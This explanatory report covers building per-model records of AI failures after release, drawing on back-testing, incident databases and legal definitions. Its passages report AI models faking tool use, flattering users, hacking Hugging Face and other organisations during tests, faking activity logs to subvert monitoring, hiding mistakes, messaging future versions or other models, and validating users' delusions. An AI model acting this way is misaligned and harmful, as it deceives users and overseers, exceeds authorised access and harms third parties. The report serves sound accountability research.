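# Compiling Per-Model Records of AI Failures After Deployment

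## What is a per-model failure record and what is it for?

A per-model failure record is a dated, sourced list of one AI model version's failures after people outside its testing team began using it. Each entry includes the version, a description of the failure, a severity grade, and the compiler's confidence that this version was responsible. A failure here means behaviour that breaks a stated standard, whether or not harm followed. Researchers and buyers can use the record to review a choice they made on other grounds.

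Those other grounds are mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts, so the scores can be compared. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft replies to patients. It compares the scores that developers publish at release and signs a contract for the top-scoring model. If someone asks a year later whether that was a good choice, the scores are little help because they predate the hospital's use of the model.

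The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results in testing and behaviour in real use. In one experiment it cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. Another cited study covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark results. These results don't make benchmarks worthless, but they do mean that a model's score can stay the same while its behaviour gets worse.

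*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive criterion validity as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. Deployment here means making a model available to people outside the testing team. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds a harder test called incremental validity, which is whether a benchmark provides information beyond general indicators of capability. A safety benchmark that only ranked models by overall ability would fail this test, even if the ranking remained accurate after release. Checking either property requires data on what happened after release, which the failure record is meant to supply.

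### The back-test

The check is a back-test, which compares forecasts fixed in advance with outcomes collected later. For AI models, it starts at release, when the researcher records the scores of a particular snapshot, a fixed set of model weights with its own identifier. Failures then accumulate over an observation window, perhaps the first six months. When the window closes, the researcher summarizes them in an outcome label, such as a count of serious failures or a rate per 100,000 conversations. The researcher compares scores with labels only after that, across as many models as possible. Recording the scores first matters because anyone who has already seen the failures can find some benchmark that would have predicted them.

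Banks have kept failure records for their risk models for decades. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision set rules for these records in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), which applies to banks that estimate their own trading risk. Each day the bank's model produces an amount that losses should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank counts the days when losses exceed that amount, called exceptions, over about 250 trading days. Two or three exceptions are normal. Up to four fall in a green zone and raise no concern. Five to nine fall in a yellow zone, where the supervisor asks questions and may raise the bank's capital requirement. Ten or more almost certainly indicate a faulty model.

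The Committee wanted the yellow zone because the test is weak. By its binomial figures, a perfectly accurate model produces five or more exceptions about one year in nine, while a model that covers only 97% of days has fewer than seven exceptions 37.5% of the time. No single threshold avoids both rejecting accurate models and accepting inaccurate ones. AI researchers have less data to work with than bank supervisors, since a bank gets some 250 new outcomes a year from one risk model, whereas a comparison of AI models gets one outcome label per model.

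Another problem from banking also applies to AI. Traders buy and sell during the day, so the day's result partly reflects positions that were not in the risk model's input. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once with actual results and once with the results an unchanged portfolio would have produced. An AI developer can likewise rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or add a tool a week after release. This changes the configuration, meaning the snapshot plus everything around it, even though the snapshot stays the same. The release-day score and the later failures may therefore come from different configurations.

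The closest published equivalent for language models is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the production figures, although the predictions used a method the team had changed after the model's release. The same graders then checked real traffic.

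OpenAI's system cards, the documents in which it reports a model's testing and known risks, include benchmark scores on prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, those scores predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the same cases. The sample is small. Nine categories over three changes of model give at most 27 cases, and the 1.5 threshold removes some of those.

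The cruder forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation had the smaller error in only 11 of 20 categories, and its advantage was in categories where the rate of misbehavior changed between the two models. This is encouraging for anyone compiling failure records, because it suggests that a model's record can help predict how its successor will behave, at least within one developer's line.

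Outsiders cannot repeat the full exercise because the real rates come from OpenAI's private logs. Williams and colleagues tried the forecasting half with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, and their forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. But they still needed OpenAI's production data to find out what the released model went on to do. An outside researcher has to piece that together from public sources.

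### A minimal record

The record below describes "calculator hacking," a failure from the OpenAI study that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The severity and confidence entries are example values, not OpenAI's.

| Model and version | Date | What happened | Source | Severity | Confidence in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
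| GPT-5.1 Thinking, in ChatGPT | From the GPT-5.1 release, within a study period of August 2025 to March 2026 | Model used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | Williams and colleagues, developer's own study | Low: misleads the user about the work done; no specific harm described | High for the release, lower for the exact snapshot and configuration |

Even this well-documented case leaves some uncertainty in the row. "GPT-5.1 Thinking" may be an alias, a name whose underlying snapshot can change, so a careful compiler would want the snapshot's identifier and a narrower date. The date matters because, for the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that updates to system prompts and other adjustments complicate the comparison, which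 is why the last column separates the release from the configuration.

The row also lacks a rate. The study does give one for GPT-5.4, at 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000. The forecast was 1.7, the study's worst prediction. Few sources other than a developer's own logs can provide such a rate. How often a failure occurs matters as much as what the failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate on a rare kind of request affects far fewer people than the same rate on a common one.

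### From occurrence to record

A failure becomes a row only after a series of steps. It occurs, someone or some monitor notices it, someone reports it, and the report becomes public. A compiler then links it to a model version and grades it. Cases drop out at every step, so the number of rows depends on much besides the model:

recorded failures = uses × failures per use × share noticed × share reported × share published × share linked × share graded

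Each share is a fraction of the cases that remained after the previous step. Suppose two models each have 320 failures. If half the cases remain after each of the five steps that follow occurrence, the first model ends up with 10 rows. If 70% remain after each step for the second model, perhaps because its users complain more and its developer publishes more, it ends up with about 54 rows and looks five times worse, even though both models had the same number of failures.

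*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) also argues, with fewer terms, that a raw count mixes how readily people report failures, how much they use the system and how often a use goes wrong. We can only partly correct for use and reporting, and each step involves a different kind of loss.

AI failures can be hard to notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The analysis covers only incidents that were detected. A user who asks for a sum and gets the right answer has no obvious way to tell that the model's search for it was fake. Even a developer looking for rare failures can miss them. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million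 has roughly a 10% chance of containing even one case.

Aviation has the longest experience with the gap between noticing a problem and reporting it. Pilots and other staff in the United States can send confidential accounts of safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. The FAA says people stay silent for several reasons, including not knowing the system exists and thinking the event too minor. It considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards but warns that they "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". NASA says on its *ASRS Database Online* page that it does not verify them. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. Similarly, a chatbot user can describe a conversation but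 can seldom identify the model snapshot that produced it.

Changes in reporting habits can also raise a count. In February 2024, the developers of Linux gained authority to issue their own identifiers for security flaws. Epoch AI (2026) notes that they then assigned these identifiers to thousands of bug fixes. The count for Linux jumped because the reporting practice had changed, so the jump isn't evidence that quality suddenly fell.

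Many reports never become public. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that when reports stay inside the company, outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers accountable. Legal duties to report are of limited help, since Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in the EU or California to publish the reports that authorities receive. Databases built on news stories over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. Multiplying all the counts by a single number can't correct this bias, because some kinds of failure hardly appear at all.

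A published account may still be useless for a per-model record. Agarwal and Nene, in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), found that the two databases they examined lacked both version numbers and detailed classifications of severity and root cause. Whoever compiles the record must therefore do most of the last two steps, linking and grading. According to Sidhu and colleagues, official report forms also differ, in that the European Commission's draft template includes a field for software versions, while the OECD's framework puts more weight on how and where people were using the system.

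### Where the idea came from

Shared failure records are much older than language models. The aviation reporting system dates from 1976, and it gives up some detail to get candid reports. Reporters get confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement if they file within ten days. Staff remove identifying information before a report enters the database, and until 1995 this included the make and model of the aircraft.

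Computer security adopted shared records to solve a different problem. In the 1990s every vendor's tool had its own names for the same weaknesses, so comparing two tools' findings took hours. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, began in 1999 to give each publicly known flaw a single identifier. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), each of the first 321 records contained only the identifier, a brief description and a pointer to further information. Separate fields for product and version came in 2018, about nineteen years after the list began. Aviation's shared record took about as long to get a regular place for the product involved.

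Both precedents shaped the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI introduced in *When AI Systems Fail* as a way to stop developers repeating one another's mistakes. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credits incident records with part of the fall in aviation deaths, which he puts at 81-fold per passenger mile since 1970. He took the idea of a shared identifier from CVE. All press reports about one event go under one incident number. Incident 3, for example, included 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The original fields cover a report's title, source, author, submitter, dates and incident number, but not the model or its version. Few submitters in 2020 could have supplied a version anyway. Incident 1 concerns unsuitable recommendations on YouTube Kids, and a parent watching the screen would not have seen a version number.

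Most existing collections still organize their records by event and mention the model only as a detail in the text, if at all. One event can involve several models, and one fault in a single model can appear in hundreds of events. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Anyone who regroups events by model has to decide this before counting failures.

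## What counts as a failure?

Before counting failures, a compiler has to decide which events qualify. The organizations that collect or regulate AI failures use several terms, including incident, hazard, flaw and serious incident, and they don't always define the same term the same way. A record that combines entries from several sources therefore mixes their definitions, and a model can look better or worse depending on which source supplied most of its entries.

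### The definitions in use

The AI Incident Database defines an incident loosely, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Nobody has to prove the harm, and the editors advise anyone unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway.

The OECD, whose definitions many governments borrow, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD collects cases for its monitor from news reports, so an entry may rest on an allegation even though the definition requires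 actual harm.

AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, includes potential harm but requires the event to be sudden, become public, and take the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". This definition would not easily cover a model whose answers slowly got worse over several months.

Legal definitions are narrower. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the rights clause has no severity threshold. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition leaves out near misses.

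California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
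- The developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

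The broadest term is "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow violations of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw need not involve harm or malicious intent. The paper also defines "incident" more broadly than the OECD does, because it includes real-world policy violations that hurt nobody.

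| Term | Must harm have occurred? | Is an allegation enough? | Does it cover misuse? | Does it cover mere poor quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database incident | No, near harm counts | Yes | Yes | No |
| OECD incident | Yes | Not by the definition, though the monitor relies on news reports | Yes | No |
| OECD hazard | No | A plausible path to harm is enough | Yes | Only if it could plausibly cause listed harm |
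| AIAAIC incident | No | Not specified, but the event must be public | Yes | Only if it causes a disruption or loss with potential harm |
| EU serious incident | Yes | No | Possibly, if a listed outcome follows | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE critical safety incident | Yes, except under the deception clause | No | Yes, above the thresholds | No |
| Flaw | No | No, the condition or behaviour must exist | Yes | Yes, if it breaks an explicit or implicit policy |

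A collection's intake rules can also differ from its stated definition. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD accept hazards and vulnerabilities as well as incidents. Anthropic's and Google's security programmes accept only vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could lead to an incident. Google describes four kinds of prompt attack, but its programme accepts only three, and it sends content violations elsewhere. A compiler therefore needs to check both the definition and the intake rules of each source.

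### Five cases

Five cases show how much the choice matters. The flattering update is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. We assume it caused public complaints but no specific injury. The serving bug represents the infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025.

A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that he could claim the discount up to 90 days after flying. The airline's policy required approval before travel. According to the news outlet SAN, the chatbot linked to this policy. The airline refused the refund, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay.

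In the paid tester's case, an outside researcher might find a way to make a model reveal other users' data and report it privately before anyone exploits it. In the last case, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 during a test.

| Case | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD incident | OECD incident or hazard | EU serious incident | SB 53 and RAISE | Flaw |
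|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering model update | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Degraded answers from a serving bug | No | Arguable | No | Arguable | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot misstating a refund policy | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | Yes |
| Flaw found by a paid tester | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model breaching outside systems during testing | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | No | Yes |
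| **Count** | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 5 |

The same five events produce from zero to five entries, depending on the definition. A California official has ruled on the breach under SB 53, but the other cells are interpretations of the definitions, and reasonable people could dispute several of them. For example, Air Canada's customer lost money, which is harm to property only on a broad reading of the OECD's list. The serving bug is hard to classify because a bad answer may do no harm until someone relies on it.

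The definition can also change which model has the worse record. Suppose Model A had the flattering update and the serving bug, and Model B had the refund error. If the compiler counts flaws, A has two and B has one. Under a strict reading of the AI Incident Database's definition, B has one incident and A has none.

### The 2026 test breaches

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company says it never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with their usual refusals reduced, and the models took test solutions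 from Hugging Face's production database. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services.

The activity began well before the announcement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff dated the first related activity to May. According to the company's technical report, published in August, the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

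OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the incidents. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest events dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by publication hadn't noticed the intrusions.

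In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring and that OpenAI had known about it. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's internal definition had therefore kept the event from the public. On 16 September the company published six more cases and, as Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a plan for disclosing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI warned that the six were not a full list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

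SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident clearly doesn't apply. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. The law counts an autonomous cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no one has reported harm close to that.

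The deception clause is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED described in July. Mission Local reports that outside investigators found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is arguably an attempt to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. The investigators' report came out in late August, after Snow's testimony. Anyone relying on the clause would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

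Anthropic's cases are further from the threshold. The company found no sign that its models had deliberately tried to escape the test environment. A setup error had left the models with internet access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the harm requirement among the concessions to opponents. An amendment limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. This spares developers from reporting every alarming test result, but it also leaves the state without an official record of precursors to a disaster.

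OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring an injury or billion-dollar loss. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

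California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used a much larger number. When he sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, he called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Bonta's office therefore counts the breach as an incident, although another state office says developers had no duty to report it.

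### Does an internal test belong in the record?

The case for leaving these breaches out is that the record covers what happens after release. A test configuration may differ greatly from the public one, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found. A prototype that never reaches the public has no release date from which to start an observation window and no public use from which to calculate a failure rate. If a breach precedes a model's release, a forecaster could also have used it as evidence, so counting it as an outcome would make any forecast that used it look more accurate than it was.

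Counting these breaches could also penalize developers that look for them. Anthropic found its cases only by searching its old test runs, and a developer that never searches would have a clean record. KQED pointed out in July that the other labs' silence didn't show they had no such cases. Meta has since disclosed unauthorized access by its models too, according to Mission Local.

The main argument for including incidents from a developer's own testing is that they can affect outsiders. Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's testing team and had not agreed to take part, so for Hugging Face the intrusion was an attack on a live service. The models may also share weights with a product on sale, and buyers would then want to know how the model behaved with fewer restrictions. SB 53 reports must state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the law allows for incidents inside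 a developer.

The breaches also provide information about individual models that is worth keeping. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, whereas the internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The company warns that three isolated events are not a controlled comparison, and the different circumstances may explain some of the difference in behavior.

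It is better to record the breaches, mark them as internal tests, and leave them out of the outcome label used to check release-day scores. Researchers studying how well developers contain their models can then select those rows, and researchers studying public products can filter them out.

### Failure by whose standard?

A failure breaks a stated standard, so the entry should name the standard. It may be the developer's specification (its published account of how the model should behave), the user's request, or the interests of a third party who never used the model.

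These standards can conflict. A flattering answer may give a user what they asked for but break the developer's rule against flattery. A model that refuses to help with a weapon frustrates the user but follows its specification and protects other people. If people compiling a record counted every unmet request as a failure, they would list a cautious model's refusals as failures even when its developer intended them.

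Air Canada's chatbot failed the customer by giving a wrong answer. The answer also contradicted the airline's policy, a standard set by the company using the model, which the model's developer may never have seen. An entry that said only "wrong answer" would not show that the fault could lie either in the model or in how the airline set it up.

Anthropic's breaches raise the same question. The company argues that its models mostly followed the test's instructions, falsely believing that everything they could reach was simulated. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but says the lengths Mythos 5 went to in one case "fall short of ideal behavior". The affected organizations suffered the same intrusion whichever explanation is right, so a compiler can record harm to a third party with high confidence and a breach of the model's specification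 with less.

OpenAI's September cases also involve more than one standard. Global News describes models that hid mistakes from users, which fails the user, and models that inserted instructions for future versions of themselves, which chiefly concerns the developer. Other models used software repositories or websites to pass information to one another, which could affect whoever runs those services. If all of these cases get a single label such as "misalignment", a buyer learns little about who was at risk.

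### Code broadly, filter later

The workable rule is to admit anything that meets the broad definition of a flaw, record each criterion in its own field, and apply narrower definitions later. Longpre and colleagues' reporting form has a similar design. It accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, asks the reporter to classify the problem early, and then shows only the questions relevant to that type.

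For the two best-documented cases, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Air Canada chatbot | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Occurred: a customer lost money | Occurred: unauthorized access to systems and data |
| Scale of harm | One fare discount | One company's production systems, plus four accounts elsewhere |
| Evidence | Tribunal ruling | Statements from both companies and a limited outside review |
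| Setting | Public use | Internal test with reduced refusals |
| Deliberate misuse by a person | No | No |
| Standard broken | User's request, airline's policy | Third party's interests |
| Became public | 2024 or earlier | 16 July 2026 |

Each definition then becomes a filter. To approximate the EU's definition of a serious incident, a researcher keeps the rows where harm occurred, its type is on the Act's list and its scale meets the relevant threshold. For the AI Incident Database's definition, the researcher adds alleged and near harm. If California changes its law, researchers can apply a new filter to the same fields without rereading every source.

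The fields must hold facts, and any legal conclusions should come from the filter. An entry such as "customer lost money" will still be useful if a definition changes, unlike "not a serious incident". If a fact is uncertain, the compiler should enter "unknown", because a blank cell could also mean that nobody checked. Researchers should choose their main filter before they see the totals, as with the benchmark scores in a back-test.

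Broad coding takes more time, and many of the extra rows will describe minor faults that most analyses discard. Analysts can filter those rows out later, but a compiler who recorded only confirmed harm would have to return to the sources to count near misses, and some of the accounts may have disappeared by then.

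## What do public incident databases record about models?

Public incident databases are a natural place to start a failure record because their editors have already gathered sources and sorted them by event. They are much less useful for looking up a particular model. Someone compiling GPT-4o's failures will find some under that name, others under ChatGPT, and others under no product name.

### How the collections work

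The AI Incident Database groups sources about the same event under one incident number. The editors call these sources reports, and they include news articles, court filings and company disclosures. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), anyone can submit a report. An editor then checks that it describes a specific event, that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and that the harm was more than ordinary inconvenience. If an event already has a number, a later lawsuit over it is added as another report under that number.

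The AI Incident Database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to its founder's slides for a US government workshop (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). By mid-November, the highest incident number on its home page was 1828. The number of incidents is probably a little lower, since editors retire the numbers of duplicates. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, did much of this work. The database credits him with 3,336 report contributions and the next named contributor with 417.

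The OECD's monitor uses software to compile entries from a commercial feed of news articles. The software groups articles about the same event, then generates a summary, labels and an explanation of why the event qualifies. In September 2026 the monitor listed roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards. That total isn't comparable with the AI Incident Database's, because it includes hazards and entries don't need an editor's approval.

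Automatic intake lets in material that a human editor would probably question. One OECD entry classifies a claim about job losses as an incident, even though its generated explanation describes the claim as unverified and anonymous. Another covers a startup's study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in simulated environments. Atherton and McGregor's rules would normally exclude such a result from the incident collection because nobody outside the test was harmed.

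The AIAAIC repository also accepts public submissions. Turri and Dzombak compared its fields with those of other collections in *Why We Need to Know More* (2023). At that time, an AIAAIC entry identified the system's operator and gave only a year for the date. A year is too coarse for a six-month observation window, so anyone compiling records would have to find the exact date in the sources.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Its rows describe events already in that database, so adding them would count those events twice. The AI Vulnerability Database, inspired by the shared list of software flaws called CVE, collects weaknesses in AI systems. Its entries can show that a flaw exists, but not that any user encountered it.

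### Which fields identify the model?

An entry in the AI Incident Database has separate fields for the developer, the deployer (whoever operated or used the system in the event), the harmed parties and the "implicated systems". The last field is where the model is listed, along with products, broad types of system and even the social media platform that carried a deepfake. The database has no separate field for a version. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

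Editors now try to name a specific system in every new incident if the sources support it, but they don't have to fill in that field for older incidents. A researcher could use the database's downloadable snapshots to calculate how often the field is filled, but the result would partly reflect how many older incidents editors have updated.

Recent incident titles give a rough idea of how often records name a model. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026, of which 11 involve chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence. Among the ten of these with the lowest incident numbers, seven titles name ChatGPT without a model, one names Character.AI, one mentions only an AI-generated video, and one names a model, GPT-4o. The systems field can contain more detail than the title, so this count doesn't measure how many records identify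 a model, but it suggests how much work remains for the compiler.

Some incident records deliberately leave the developer unnamed. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer a developer from a system's style or popularity, which would tend to attribute unidentified cases to the market leader. A tool can also remain unidentified despite heavy press coverage. The AI Incident Database page for "unknown generative AI tools" includes an incident about Russian disinformation in the 2024 US election, which has 14 reports.

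The OECD's entries have fields for industry, affected stakeholders, type of harm, business function and the system's task, but not for developer, model or version. A model's name appears only if the generated title or summary includes it, so a text search is the only way to find it.

### What can be recovered in practice?

Four entries show the range.

| Incident number and event | Model or product in the title or summary | What a compiler still needs |
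|---|---|---|
| 1569: suicide attempt in California, March 2025 | GPT-4o | The snapshot, or snapshots, in use over several weeks |
| 1783: death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, April 2026 | ChatGPT | The model and the snapshot |
| 1106: delusions among several chatbot users | "Chatbots" | Who used which model, and when |
| 1828: AI agents attempting to exploit Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | None | The developer and the model |

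The most informative entry is the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o Allegedly Reinforced California Man Michael Lines's Delusions Before Suicide Attempt* (2026). Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot validated his belief that he was Jesus and failed to redirect him when he expressed suicidal intent. The entry includes one Reuters report and a link to the complaint. Its systems field lists ChatGPT, GPT-4o, chatbots, large language models and OpenAI's large language models. A compiler can therefore attribute the alleged failure to GPT-4o with fair confidence. Which snapshot he used is harder to establish, because GPT-4o is an alias and OpenAI was still changing the model that spring.

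The OECD's *ChatGPT-4o Allegedly Exacerbates Bipolar Disorder, Leading to Self-Harm* (2026) covers the same case. It is dated 1 July 2026, the day of the lawsuit, whereas the AI Incident Database uses 28 March 2025, the day of the overdose. Anyone who took the OECD's date as the date of the failure would place it 15 months too late and might blame a later model. The generated explanation also treats the lawsuit as confirmation that the harm happened as described, although the human editor kept the word "allegedly".

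The AI Incident Database created its entry on 4 July 2026, more than a year after the event. A compiler who stopped collecting when the observation window closed would have missed it. The window should apply to the date of the failure, and collection should continue long after the window closes.

The Lebanese case has six reports but less information about the model. Its title and summary in the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* listing mention only ChatGPT. If the complaint or the family's chat logs become public, they might show which model was involved.

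Incident 1106 combines the experiences of several people, and one of its four reports is Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025). A per-model record would need to split the incident into one row per person, and some rows would probably have no model listed. For Incident 1828, Epoch AI chose not to name the models that a testing firm's agents had used, because it had not verified which ones they were. A per-model record should list the model for that incident as "unknown".

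### From 1,365 records to 480

Researchers who use the AI Incident Database usually discard much of it. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) report how many records they discarded at each step. They examined incidents from 2020 to 2026 to see whether the monitoring, reporting and impact assessments that regulators expect were visible when AI systems failed.

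| Step | Records left | Share of the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 1,365 | 100% |
| Text search and manual review for relevance to governance after deployment | 1,123 | 82% |
| Removal of malicious misuse and pure misinformation | 568 | 42% |
| Two more rounds of manual review, removing scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other weak fits | 480 | 35% |

The team then ran automated keyword searches for evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework. In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Organizations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the Act, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

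The compliance figures need caution. News reports rarely describe a company's monitoring, so a report that doesn't mention any is weak evidence that the company had none, as Mumtaz and colleagues partly acknowledge. The EU adopted the Act only in June 2024, so it did not bind anyone in the earlier incidents. The contrast between 87.5% and 5.3% is also partly circular, because the compliance code was based in part on how each incident came to light. Mumtaz and colleagues did not check their automated codes against expert judgement, which they leave to future research.

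The records that the study excluded are more useful than its findings to someone building outcome labels. The largest exclusion removed 555 records of misuse and misinformation. That made sense for a study of corporate governance, but a per-model record can't simply exclude the same categories, because some misuse involves a model failure. An image generator hasn't necessarily failed if a scammer uses it and it works as its developer intended, but a chatbot has failed if it helps with a request that its developer said it would refuse. McGregor's slides treat the chatbot case as a security incident. Someone compiling per-model records would have to reread the 555 records to separate the two kinds of case.

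None of the steps required the model to be known, either. Requiring that would shrink the sample further, and the remaining incidents would be split among many models and versions. In Atherton's batch of 148 incidents, the groups most likely to involve language models (chatbots, AI agents, and errors in legal and other formal records) total 41. With numbers this small, reclassifying one or two incidents could change which model looks worse. Anyone who publishes labels should also publish a table of exclusions like the one above, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the filter.

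### Events that do not fit in one row

Even a careful editor cannot fit some events neatly into a database entry. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the events that gave them the most trouble.

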